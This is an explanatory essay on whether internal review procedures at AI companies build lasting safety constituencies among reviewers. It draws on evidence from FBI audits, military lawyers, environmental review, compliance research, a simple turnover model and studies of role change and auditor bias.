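# Do internal review procedures build lasting safety constituencies inside AI developers?

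## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

An internal review procedure is a required step in which designated staff examine a decision before or after an organisation takes it. Banks, hospitals and armies have long used such procedures. Developers of advanced AI have begun to adopt them, partly because new laws require it and partly under policies they wrote themselves. At an AI company, a committee might read the safety case for a new model (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), or auditors might examine how the company handles risk. The usual argument for these procedures is that they improve decisions. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, argues that an audit team would make risk management more effective and give a company's board a more accurate view of the risk. Another hope is that people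 whose job is to question risky work will come to care about safety for its own sake, and will keep defending it after the company's leaders lose interest. AI companies are too young to show whether that happens, so much of the evidence comes from older professions with similar jobs.

Two episodes from the US government show how much reviewers can differ. In 2001, after the court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance had complained about errors in 75 applications, the FBI adopted a fact-checking routine for its applications, called the Woods Procedures. The agent on the case assembles a file with a document supporting every factual claim, and the agent's supervisor reviews the file and signs a form certifying that the supporting documents are there. Auditors from the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General later sampled 29 applications. Their *Audit of the Federal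 Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) records more than 400 breaches of the procedure, with at least one in every application. The department told the court about 209 errors, four of which it judged material. The auditors found no evidence of the supervisors' review except their signatures.

In the other episode, in early 2003, a Pentagon working group was drafting a policy on interrogating detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The group relied on Justice Department lawyers, whose opinions carry great weight across the executive branch and who had read the law as giving interrogators very wide latitude. *The JAG Memos on Military Interrogation and OLC's Legal Analysis* (Lederman, 2005) reproduces the replies of the armed services' senior lawyers. Rear Admiral Michael Lohr, the Navy's Judge Advocate General, accepted that the torture statute, the Constitution and the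 Geneva Conventions did not cover these prisoners. That removed most of the rules that would normally have supported an objection, but he objected anyway. He asked whether the American public would think the services had condoned practices that were "technically legal" but at odds with the country's values, and he wanted someone to ask the decision-makers directly, "is this the 'right thing' for U.S. military personnel?"

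This contrast may come partly from the reviewers' positions rather than their values. Much of what the other military lawyers wrote concerned legal exposure. Major General Thomas Romig of the Army doubted that any court would accept the Justice Department's "necessity" defence, and warned that soldiers could face prosecution. A lawyer indifferent to torture might have written the same. The FBI supervisors were running the investigations whose paperwork they checked, and the auditors thought this left them open to confirmation bias.

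### Terms

Review staff are the people an organisation employs to carry out a review procedure. Line managers are the managers responsible for the work under review, such as commanders, traders and heads of model training. By these definitions, the FBI supervisor was a line manager doing a reviewer's task, and Lohr was review staff. Internal audit, as Schuett uses the term, is stricter than either arrangement because the team assesses risk management continuously, reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management.

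A safety constituency is a group inside an organisation that holds safety norms and presses for them, even when superiors would prefer otherwise. One person is not a constituency, nor is a department that agrees with safety in principle but never raises it. The opposite outcome is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible form of a procedure without changing the decisions it is meant to govern. The FBI signatures look like symbolic compliance. The auditors could not assess how thorough the supervisors had been, but they wrote that so many missed errors raised serious questions about whether the reviews were adequate.

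Review staff may also have outside backing from a regulator, a court, a legislature, a profession or the press. This backing complicates the evidence because it may make reviewers look braver than they are.

### Mandates in law and mandates a company can repeal

The mandate is the rule that requires the procedure. It can be a law, a regulator's order or the organisation's own policy, and these differ mostly in who can revoke them.

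The AI developer Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy also committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic released that version in September 2023 and a substantially rewritten one in February 2026, and its published list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May. No legislature had to vote on the policy or its revisions. By contrast, the US Inspector General Act of 1978, which created watchdogs inside federal agencies, can be amended only by Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*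 (2026), Congress has substantially amended the act four times, generally to add inspectors and to strengthen their independence and accountability.

Many mandates fall somewhere in between. The FBI wrote the Woods Procedures itself, but it did so while a dissatisfied court was watching. Company policies can also become law. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for AI statutes in California, New York and the European Union. A company could in principle make its own rules harder to undo. An article in Lawfare urged AI developers to shield their internal overseers from the profit motive and the ordinary company hierarchy, with protections modelled on those of independent government agencies.

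The type of mandate affects what counts as good evidence of a constituency. A statute can keep an office open whether or not anyone inside it cares about safety, so the office's survival is weak evidence that they do. If a company repeals its own policy and the reviewers keep pressing for what it required, that is much stronger evidence. But a company free to repeal the policy is usually also free to dismiss the reviewers, and their silence after a dismissal doesn't show that they were indifferent.

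### Three tests

The norm test is whether review staff hold the norm at all. What they do where the mandate gives them no instructions is better evidence of this than completed forms or general statements of concern. Examples are an extra check nobody asked for, or an objection like Lohr's that continues after the legal argument has run out. Completed forms cannot settle the question because committed and indifferent reviewers both complete them, and general statements cannot because the reviewers' employer pays them to be concerned.

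The cost test is whether they press for the norm even when they could lose a promotion, the goodwill of colleagues or their job by doing so. In 2003 the military lawyers put in writing their disagreement with a policy that the administration plainly wanted, but they went no further. Eugene Fidell, a specialist in military law, told Voice of America in 2005 that he was surprised that "None of the Judge Advocates General quit in protest". Requiring resignation is probably too strict, since a reviewer who resigns also hands the post to somebody more pliable. But an objection that carries no risk is weak evidence, and the risk can change quickly. After the Secretary of Defense dismissed the services' top lawyers in 2025, a serving Army lawyer, or JAG, told CNN that "No JAG is trying to rock the boat or get noticed." If that officer is right, lawyers who still hold the norm have stopped pressing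 for it, so they would pass the norm test but fail the cost test.

A group passes the survival test if it keeps pressing its cause after a change of rule, leader or budget. Individual members can leave, provided their successors take up the same cause. An office fails if it stops objecting, even if it keeps its name, its staff and its place on the organisation chart. This makes the test slow, and the result is still open for many organisations, such as companies whose leaders have always supported their reviewers.

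### Selection and socialisation

Even if a review office passes all three tests, the review procedure may have had nothing to do with it. People who already held the norm may have been hired into the office or chosen to work there (selection), or the work may have changed what the reviewers value (socialisation). Both processes produce an office full of committed reviewers, and a visitor who interviews them once cannot tell which process was responsible.

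In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues surveyed recruits to an English police force in the second week of training, before any had worked alongside operational officers. The recruits already valued conformity and power more, and independent thought less, than a national sample of the same age range. Nine months later, after experienced officers had tutored them and they had carried out some police duties, including arrests, their values had not moved any further in the expected direction. A researcher who had surveyed only serving officers would have found police-like values and might well have concluded that the job had produced them.

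Only 39 recruits in the study answered both surveys, enough by the researchers' own calculation to detect a medium-sized change but not a small one, and nine months is a short time in a career. In the same project, Polish migrants to Britain, whose lives had changed in many more respects, showed clearer signs of socialisation. Bardi and colleagues also measured broad values, which they expect to be harder to shift than specific attitudes. They cite earlier research in which engineering students grew more punitive towards criminals during their degrees while social science students did not. A norm such as "no model ships before the evaluations are finished" is closer to an attitude than to a basic value, so review work might instil it without changing anyone's basic values.

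Following the same people before and after they take a review job is therefore much better than interviewing them once, but it still needs a comparison group. Two studies of public service motivation (roughly, the wish to serve the public through one's work) show why. *Public Service Motivation and Sectoral Employment in Russia* tracked university students into employment. The more motivated students were more likely to end up in public jobs. Motivation rose after the students started work, but it rose at about the same rate in public jobs and private firms. Anyone following only the civil servants would have concluded that government work had raised their motivation. In *Public Service Motivation and Public Sector Employment in Korea*, motivation fell after people started work in every sector, and the gap between public and private employees did not change. Following only the public employees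 would have suggested that government work lowers motivation. For an AI company, the equivalent design would measure engineers' views before some of them moved into review, then measure the views of both those who moved and those who stayed in model training.

The other useful comparison, between similar organisations with and without the mandate, can show an effect that tracking individuals misses. A mandate creates jobs, committed people apply for them, and people who had been scattered or working elsewhere come together in one office with a budget and access to information. The procedure has then built a constituency without changing anyone's mind. That may be nearly as useful in practice as changing minds, but it is more fragile because it depends on a supply of committed applicants and on who does the hiring. A hostile leader can reverse it by hiring differently, whereas socialisation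 would also work, at least to some extent, on that leader's appointees.

Comparing organisations can mislead, because the companies that volunteer for review may be the ones that already cared about safety. The comparison is most convincing when a law imposes review on some organisations but not on similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. Without some comparison of this kind, even a visible safety constituency is weak evidence that review procedures helped build it. For example, employee campaigns such as those at AI companies in 2026 can show that people inside a company will press for safety, but not whether a review procedure contributed.

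### Caring and winning

A constituency can exist without getting its way, so a defeat doesn't show that nobody cared. The military lawyers of 2003 lost, although some of them did care. According to Human Rights First's *Memos Reveal Military Lawyers’ Anger Over White House Interrogation Policy*, the working group's report became the legal framework for the interrogation policy that the Pentagon put into effect at Guantánamo on 16 April 2003, a few weeks after the last of the memos.

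Conversely, a fall in errors or accidents after a company introduces review is good news, but it isn't evidence that the company has acquired a safety constituency. Review can prevent harm just because people follow a rule, for as long as the rule lasts and somebody enforces it. Of the 209 errors in the FBI applications, 162 related to concerns that the DOJ auditors had raised after comparing each application with its supporting file. The supervisors had certified that comparison, and a supervisor with no interest in civil liberties would have caught many of the same errors by doing it.

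### Three professions for comparison

Judge advocates are uniformed lawyers who advise military commanders and the civilian heads of the armed services. They can warn against an order but cannot veto it. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles prevent judge advocates in tactical units from safeguarding against misuse of the military. Senator Hirono's office points out in a letter that federal law forbids defence officials to interfere with the independent advice of the Army's and Air Force's top lawyers. But the Secretary of Defense was still able to fire the heads of the services' legal corps in February 2025.

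Inspectors general are watchdogs inside US federal agencies who report to both the agency head and Congress. The President or the agency head can remove them, but in most cases must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. Inspectors general can open audits that the agency head generally cannot stop, and they can subpoena documents. According to the Congressional Research Service, they recommend corrective action to the agency but do not run its programmes.

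Compliance officers are employees who check that their company obeys the law. When the DOJ assesses a company's compliance programme, it asks whether these officers have enough seniority, resources and autonomy from management, as ACC Docket's *An Open Letter to the US Department of Justice Criminal Division* explains. Companies differ in who can dismiss compliance officers and who can overrule them when they try to block a deal. FCPA Compliance Report's *Day 16 of One Month to Operationalizing Your Compliance Program* proposes asking whether someone the compliance officer is investigating could fire that officer, and concludes that the officer is not independent if so.

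## Theories of how review duties create advocates, and why they might not

A law that requires a review can't also require the reviewers to care about the result, so people who expect a safety constituency to form are relying on a chain of effects, any of which could fail.

A review mandate creates jobs that attract people who already care about what is being protected. A wildlife biologist is more likely than a dam engineer to apply for a job assessing what dams do to fish. In these jobs, they learn things that outsiders can't see, such as which alternatives the engineers dropped and why. They also have a personal stake, because their standing depends on managers taking review seriously. If they belong to a profession, they can cite its standards against a superior and turn to other employers if the argument goes badly. Reviews also produce written warnings, which are riskier for managers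 to ignore because a court, a journalist or a campaign group can use them later.

People change their minds only in the middle of this chain, where they gain information and a stake from the work. The other steps are selection, job security and outside backing.

Corporate compliance shows the professional part most clearly. Baer (2025), in *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World*, describes a field that has thrived for three decades despite notable failures and has created a lucrative industry. A compliance officer who falls out with one bank can look for work at another, but reviewers in a very young field may not have that option. Baer also thinks that political polarisation now threatens the field. A profession whose members disagree about what counts as wrongdoing would have weaker standards for them to rely on.

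### Environmental impact statements

The fullest argument that review duties create advocates comes from environmental review. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement, covering likely effects and alternatives, before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that has properly described the damage may still go ahead, because the act doesn't require it to choose the least harmful option. This seems to invite symbolic compliance. For about a decade, Lynton Caldwell, who had helped design the act, was almost the only scholar who insisted that the statements made a significant difference to decisions.

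Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, explains how review duties can bring advocates into an agency. Congress could not work out the right decision for every dam and timber sale, but it could set up a process resembling scientific criticism, in which agencies had to state their evidence and informed critics could attack it. The foresters who ran the Forest Service and the engineers who ran the Corps could not write statements that would stand up to such critics, so both agencies hired environmental specialists and gave them a place in planning.

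These analysts had no veto, but they could warn engineers that a weak statement would let an environmental group take the agency to court and hold up the project. Without the threat of a lawsuit, that warning would have been only a colleague's opinion. Without the analyst's statement, in turn, the group would often have struggled to find out what the project would do. Taylor's argument rests on this mutual dependence between analysts and outside groups.

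Taylor found real but limited change at both agencies. Some of the worst proposals disappeared, and analysts won changes that reduced damage at modest cost. They had less success against projects with strong political support, which were common at the Corps because its dams and channels often have sponsors in Congress. These findings are better evidence that analysts had influence than that review work changed their values. Analysts may press hard because a credible threat of a lawsuit from outside makes pressing effective, and the agencies were recruiting from disciplines whose members already tended to care about rivers and wildlife.

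In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide regulations on impact statements, and the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a statement must cover. The act still stands, but the threat of lawsuits, which gave Taylor's analysts their leverage, is now weaker.

Analysts without that threat would be more like the staff of the advisory offices that the law professor Margo Schlanger studied. Those staff risk losing influence if they object too much and losing their purpose if they object too little.

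### Review as ceremony

The sceptics have a different explanation for why the posts exist. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations often adopt a department or procedure because outsiders regard it as proper, whether or not it helps the work. In one of their examples, once the law, unions and public opinion treat safety as a recognised speciality, a company needs a safety department to avoid looking negligent, much as it needs a No Smoking sign even if nobody enforces it. Having the expected departments gives a company legitimacy, which brings in money and improves its chance of survival.

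Ceremonial rules can get in the way of the work, because a general rule rarely fits every case and following it to the letter takes time. Meyer and Rowan think organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while daily work goes on more or less separately. Managers set vague goals, hand difficult matters to professionals and avoid collecting figures on results, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. For example, Meyer and Rowan say that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates.

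In such an organisation, a genuine inspection can give offence because it implies that somebody may not be doing the job. It may also turn up facts that damage the legitimacy the structure was meant to secure. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect these organisations to keep inspection to a minimum, and expect outside bodies, including accreditors and government agencies, to go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking them. This is awkward for a review office, whose purpose is to inspect. The company wants to have the office but would prefer that it didn't find much, so the reviewers with the most conviction are the least convenient to employ.

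Meyer and Rowan don't think participants who support the public façade are cynics. They write that these participants also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", so staff hired largely for show may well do real work. But the backstage work Meyer and Rowan mean is informal coordination that keeps things running and spares the organisation embarrassment, whereas Rear Admiral Lohr's memo on interrogation did the opposite. The article also reports no tests of its six propositions, though it suggests ways to test them.

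### Symbolic compliance and the courts

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, asked which laws are most likely to produce this kind of structure. In *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991) argue that US employment discrimination law encourages it because the law is ambiguous about what compliance means, puts more weight on procedure than on results, and is fairly weakly enforced. An employer that can't tell exactly what the law requires can still show that it is paying attention, for instance by setting up an internal complaint procedure.

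Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints at ten large employers in one Midwestern state. Nine of the ten said avoiding litigation was a major reason for having the procedure. But all ten said attention to equal opportunity was good management, and one claimed the company would keep it up without the law because "we think it's the right thing to do". The handlers seemed to investigate complaints seriously. Two said that, if anything, they put the burden of proof on the employer, which is tougher on the employer than the legal rule.

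The complaint process therefore had some substance, but the handlers made little direct use of legal standards in judging complaints. They tried to settle matters quickly and to the complainant's satisfaction, and they tended not to declare publicly what counted as discrimination. An employee who complained might get a better result than a court would have given, but other employees learned nothing about their rights. The sample was small and not random, and the handlers were describing their own work, so the findings may be too favorable.

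The handlers in these interviews appear to have cared about a version of the norm that their employers found easy to accept, so they don't fit a simple division between committed and indifferent reviewers. The same could happen in an AI company if "don't release the model until we know it is safe" gradually became "settle the reviewers' concerns before the launch date". Staff who had absorbed the second norm would be sincere and hard-working, but they would be of little use as a safety constituency.

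A single mandate also affects people in the same organisation differently. In *Governing Inside the Organization*, an ethnography of safety practices at several sites, the sociologists Garry Gray and Susan Silbey found that some staff saw the regulator as an ally and others saw it as a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their contact with it was. The theory that review duties create advocates best fits the staff who see the regulator as an ally.

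Edelman's later work concerns how courts treat these structures. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) describes "legal endogeneity", a process in which companies decide among themselves what compliance looks like and judges then adopt their answer. Grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies become symbols of compliance first inside firms and later in court. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated having such structures as a sign of fair treatment without looking at how they worked. But some of those employers probably had the stronger case anyway, and judges may have cited the grievance procedure only as an extra reason for a decision they had reached on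 other grounds, so the correlation doesn't show how many rulings the structures changed.

Even with that caveat, legal endogeneity is a serious problem for Taylor's mechanism, which depends on courts being able to tell a thorough review from a poor one. If judges accept the existence of a review as evidence of good faith, outside groups have little basis for threatening a lawsuit, and inside analysts have little legal risk to warn about. Taylor and Edelman therefore disagree partly about how closely judges examine reviews. Impact statements were public documents that hostile experts could criticize in detail, whereas most internal complaint files stay inside the company.

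### What reviewers gain from review

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, shares Edelman's doubts about courts. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) begins with the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, introduced in 1991. Under these guidelines, a court multiplies a convicted company's base fine by a figure between 0.05 and 4, and an effective compliance programme can cut the fine by up to 60 per cent. The expected features include a code of conduct, training, a reporting channel and a senior person in charge. These are easy to imitate, and after an offence a judge has trouble telling a working programme from an imitation. A company that makes money by breaking the law can therefore adopt the programme and keep breaking the law.

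Krawiec found only three large studies that tested whether compliance programmes reduce lawbreaking, and none found a deterrent effect. In the most recent, on workplace safety, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations. According to Krawiec, the researchers suspected that some firms were using the programmes as cover, though firms with bad records may also have had more reason to adopt them. Later research on banks raised the possibility of moral licensing, in which managers take more risks because they feel the review department has made them respectable. All these studies measured conduct rather than the beliefs of compliance staff.

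Krawiec's account of motive bears more directly on whether a safety constituency forms. Compliance professionals benefit when the law is vague and the danger looks large, because companies then need more help interpreting the law and protecting themselves. People in the industry reportedly called the 1991 guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act". Krawiec cites research which found that personnel journals published alarmist articles about wrongful-dismissal lawsuits at a time when, by one estimate, jury trials in such cases cost employers less than three dollars per worker a year. Such articles tend to recommend remedies that compliance staff provide for a living. The managers of a compliance unit can also be expected to favour whichever reading of the law gives the unit more power, though Krawiec thinks they may sincerely convince themselves that what is good for them is good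 for the company.

Krawiec's account is a less charitable version of Taylor's "stake". In both, reviewers want managers to take review seriously, but in Krawiec's the procedure creates a constituency for review, which only partly overlaps with a constituency for safety. This complicates the norm test, because an extra check that nobody asked for is weaker evidence of commitment if it also enlarges the department. Reviewers give better evidence when they recommend handing some of the department's work to a better-placed outside auditor, or tell managers that a fashionable risk is small.

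### What the accounts predict

The hopeful account implies that, on the norm test, review staff will raise dangers outside their mandate, including ones that bring their department no extra work. On Meyer and Rowan's account, reviewers would be discreet and agreeable, and might be quite attached to their jobs. On Edelman's, they would hold a softened version of the norm, and on Krawiec's, they would ask for more review whatever the problem was.

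Looking at when reviewers object despite personal risk separates the two accounts better. If the hopeful account is correct, reviewers with a professional licence, a good job market or a litigant watching should object more often than equally committed reviewers without them, because outside backing and other employers make objecting less risky. The sceptics expect objections to track the employer's legal danger instead, and to fade once the lawyers say the danger has passed. The military lawyers of 2003 raised both legal and moral objections, so they don't fit either pattern neatly.

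The accounts imply different results on the survival test once the mandate is gone. If the work has changed what reviewers value, they should keep pressing for safety, at least for a while. Taylor's mechanism is less encouraging, because analysts who can no longer point to a lawsuit lose influence even if they keep their convictions. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, the office could survive a repeal if customers, insurers and the public still think a respectable company ought to have one, though its staff might inspect even less than before. Krawiec's argument suggests that the staff would look for another legal risk to manage.

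### A small model of turnover

How long a committed office lasts depends on hiring, persuasion and discouragement, and some arithmetic helps to show how these interact. The model below is this text's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let c be the share of review staff who are committed to the norm. Each year a fraction q of the staff leave and new people take their places, of whom a share p are committed on arrival. A fraction s of the uncommitted come round to the norm during the year, and a fraction d of the committed give up on it. The yearly change in c is then

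$$\Delta c = q(p - c) + s(1 - c) - dc$$

and the share settles where that change is zero, at

$$c^* = \frac{qp + s}{q + s + d}$$

Suppose a quarter of the staff leave each year (q = 0.25) and 60 per cent of new hires are committed (p = 0.6). Suppose also that each year a tenth of the uncommitted staff become committed (s = 0.1) and a twentieth of the committed staff stop being so (d = 0.05). The committed share settles at 0.625, slightly above the 0.6 that recruitment alone would produce.

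Now suppose a new head of department starts hiring differently, and only a fifth of new recruits are committed (p = 0.2). The committed share of staff falls from nearly two-thirds towards 0.375, closing 40 per cent of the remaining gap each year. After three years it is about 0.43, so committed staff have lost their majority even though nobody was dismissed. If nobody ever changes their mind (s = d = 0), the share settles at p, so recruitment alone determines the long-run share.

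The model also gives an idea of how long it might take to tell selection from socialisation. A second office that changes nobody's mind but recruits 62.5 per cent committed people would look identical to the first. If p then falls to 0.2 in both, three years later the first office stands at about 0.43 and the second at about 0.38, a difference of two people in a department of 40. The offices eventually settle at 0.375 and 0.2, but a researcher would have to wait much longer than three years to see the difference clearly.

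A leader who can't control hiring can lower morale instead. If 60 per cent of recruits are still committed, but objecting becomes so unrewarding that a quarter of the committed give up each year (d = 0.25), the committed share settles at about 0.42, nearly as low as the hiring change would take it. Dismissals work faster than either. Replacing half the original office at once with recruits of whom a fifth are committed immediately cuts the share from 0.625 to about 0.41.

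The model treats commitment as all or nothing. It also assumes that committed people leave no faster than anyone else, which is doubtful in an office whose head dislikes them, and that newcomers are as easy to win over in a hostile office as in a friendly one. If newcomers learn the norm mainly from committed colleagues, s should shrink as those colleagues disappear. Setting s at 0.16 times the current committed share gives the same starting point of 0.625, but after the change in hiring the committed share settles at about 0.27 instead of 0.375. Socialisation that depends on committed colleagues protects an office well against a few bad hires, but rather poorly against a sustained change in who does the hiring.

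## Experiments and before-and-after studies of people given new roles

The turnover model requires a measured figure for how many uncommitted reviewers come to accept the norm each year. A before-and-after study could supply one, but the closest existing study is seventy years old and was done at a home appliance manufacturer.

### Foremen and stewards

Seymour Lieberman (1956), in *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants*, followed workers at a unionised company in the American Midwest. In the autumn of 1951 Lieberman surveyed about 2,350 of them, nearly everyone on the shop floor. Over about the next nine months, the company promoted 23 of these workers to foreman, and another 35 became union stewards. Foremen ran production for management, while stewards took up workers' grievances against it. In December 1952 Lieberman surveyed both groups again, along with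 46 workers matched to the foremen and 35 matched to the stewards. The matched workers had stayed in their old roles and had started out with similar backgrounds and attitudes to those of the new foremen or stewards.

The new foremen moved towards management. Seventy per cent rated the company more favourably as a place to work than they had as workers, compared with 47 per cent of their matched group. The stewards moved towards the union, but less far. On the same question, 46 per cent of both the stewards and their matched group had become more favourable to the company. But 23 per cent of the stewards (eight of 35) had become less favourable, compared with 11 per cent (four of 35) of their matched group.

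Lieberman had surveyed everyone before the promotions, so the foremen's views in 1952 can't simply be the views that got them promoted. But managers chose the foremen rather than promoting workers at random, and they may have picked ambitious men who were already starting to think like managers, a change that a single earlier survey could miss.

The foremen changed more than the stewards, but the stewards are the closer match for review staff. Foremen are line managers, while the stewards' job was to question management's decisions by appealing to a set of rules. Lieberman's explanation is still fairly encouraging for anyone hoping that review work creates advocates. A foreman did the job all day, left the union and acquired new colleagues, whereas a steward spent a few hours a week on union business and otherwise kept working beside the same people. On that account, a full-time safety reviewer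 who works among other reviewers should change more than the stewards did. But the stewards also had a union behind them and owed their posts to their fellow workers, whereas company reviewers usually owe theirs to the company.

Lieberman offered two reasons why a role might change attitudes. People in a new job compare themselves with a new group and pick up its views, and they want their opinions to fit the work they now do. Both reasons apply equally to a reviewer who spends the day asking hard questions and to one who spends it helping product teams get through review on time.

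### Whose side the reviewer is on

Laboratory work on conflicts of interest shows how little it can take to bias reviewers towards the people who hire them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five short accounting problems, chosen because the rules didn't settle them. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for an investor who was considering putting money into the company. All of them then judged whether the company's proposed accounts complied with the rules and what the right figures would be.

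Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. The first group's own figures also favoured the company, though the researchers didn't count that difference as statistically significant. The gap in approvals is modest, but it came only from a line in the instructions, as nobody had met a client or stood to lose a fee. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. Years of experience made no difference to their answers.

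The study had no comparison group of auditors who worked for neither the company nor the investor, so it can't show whether the company's auditors became lenient or the investor's became strict. The second possibility is more encouraging for a safety office, because if answering to an investor makes an auditor more sceptical, answering to a board committee or a regulator might do the same for a reviewer of AI models.

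Two further experiments tested whether people believed their slanted judgements or were only saying what the client wanted. The participants this time were paid volunteers, mostly in their twenties, and their job was closer to advising on a sale than to auditing. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents commented on their client's valuation in a report that both sides would see. Each agent then wrote a private valuation for the experimenter. They were told to be as impartial as possible and would earn a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of a figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. That figure was $14 million.

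In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their valuations, because they had a financial reason to be accurate and no client watching. The agents suspected that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the professors'.

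The experimenters also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat $9, some earned more if their client struck a better deal, and some could get extra money afterwards if the client chose to give it. Pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, and agents on the flat fee drifted too. In the other experiment, all the agents got the flat fee, but the experimenters varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, while others first chatted with them about their home towns and hobbies. That made no significant difference either, and the average private valuations were again well apart, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

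Pay and friendship may still matter. Each experiment had 56 agents spread over six conditions, about nine in each, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Agents who never met their client showed a bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, though the gap could be chance. In both experiments, taking a side shifted private belief, even for people with nothing to gain by it.

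*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often don't realise how far they have been compromised. The experiments are consistent with that lack of awareness, but they can't show a gradual change because they lasted only a single session. They also measured estimates of a company's value, and a person can be wrong by $4 million without having changed any moral view. The danger for a review office is that staff still sincerely hold the safety norm while their judgement of whether a particular model meets it drifts towards the launch team's, a change that no questionnaire about the norm would detect.

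### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

If reviewers' judgement depends on who hires them, changing who hires them should change their reviews. Researchers tested this with real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must pay a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Control plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, less than the usual cost of taking the readings and having a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

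In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 of them to a different system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

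Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings clustered just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. A separate survey, roughly six months after the last audits, found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

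The auditors' circumstances seem to have mattered more than their values in this experiment. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly at the plants where it worked under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Socialisation also seems unlikely, because an auditor who had come to care about accurate readings should have taken them everywhere, including at the plants still paying for a favourable report. The comparison may hide some carry-over, and since a firm can employ several teams, different people may have done the two kinds of work. Even so, the gap within firms is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new rules had made the auditors themselves more honest.

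This result and the laboratory finding that pay made no difference can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. The volunteers believed their slanted valuations, so they saw nothing to correct when offered a $3 bonus for accuracy. An auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows that it's false, and can stop as soon as lying becomes risky. The Gujarat reforms also came as a package, so the random assignment can't show how much of the effect came from pay rather than from the repeat visits or the plant's loss of the right to choose its auditor. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence, though, that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

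These were outside auditors, and a third party can't randomly assign a company's own review staff to it. Those staff would also lack the considerable support the regulator gave here. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, one of the study's funders, notes that the regulator approved the changes in advance and had a place on the study team. The nearest equivalent inside a company would be for someone other than the head of model training to choose the reviewers and set their pay, and for an outsider to repeat a sample of their checks without warning.

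### When people leave the role

Lieberman surveyed the appliance company a third time in December 1954. By then a recession had forced it to cut jobs, and 8 of the 23 foremen were ordinary workers again, while 12 were still foremen. The demotions were largely a result of the recession rather than a punishment for the foremen's opinions, so the survey is an unusually good opportunity to see what happens to people's attitudes after they lose a role.

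The men who had stayed foremen kept their new views or held them more firmly. Among the eight men who had returned to the shop floor, most views went back to what they had been. When they were workers in 1951, one of the eight thought the union should not have more say in setting work standards. Five thought so as foremen, and only one did after returning. The number with a good opinion of the company as a place to work rose from two to six and then fell only to four, so a little of the change may have lasted. Results for the fourteen former stewards who were ordinary workers again were less clear, partly because their views had changed little as stewards.

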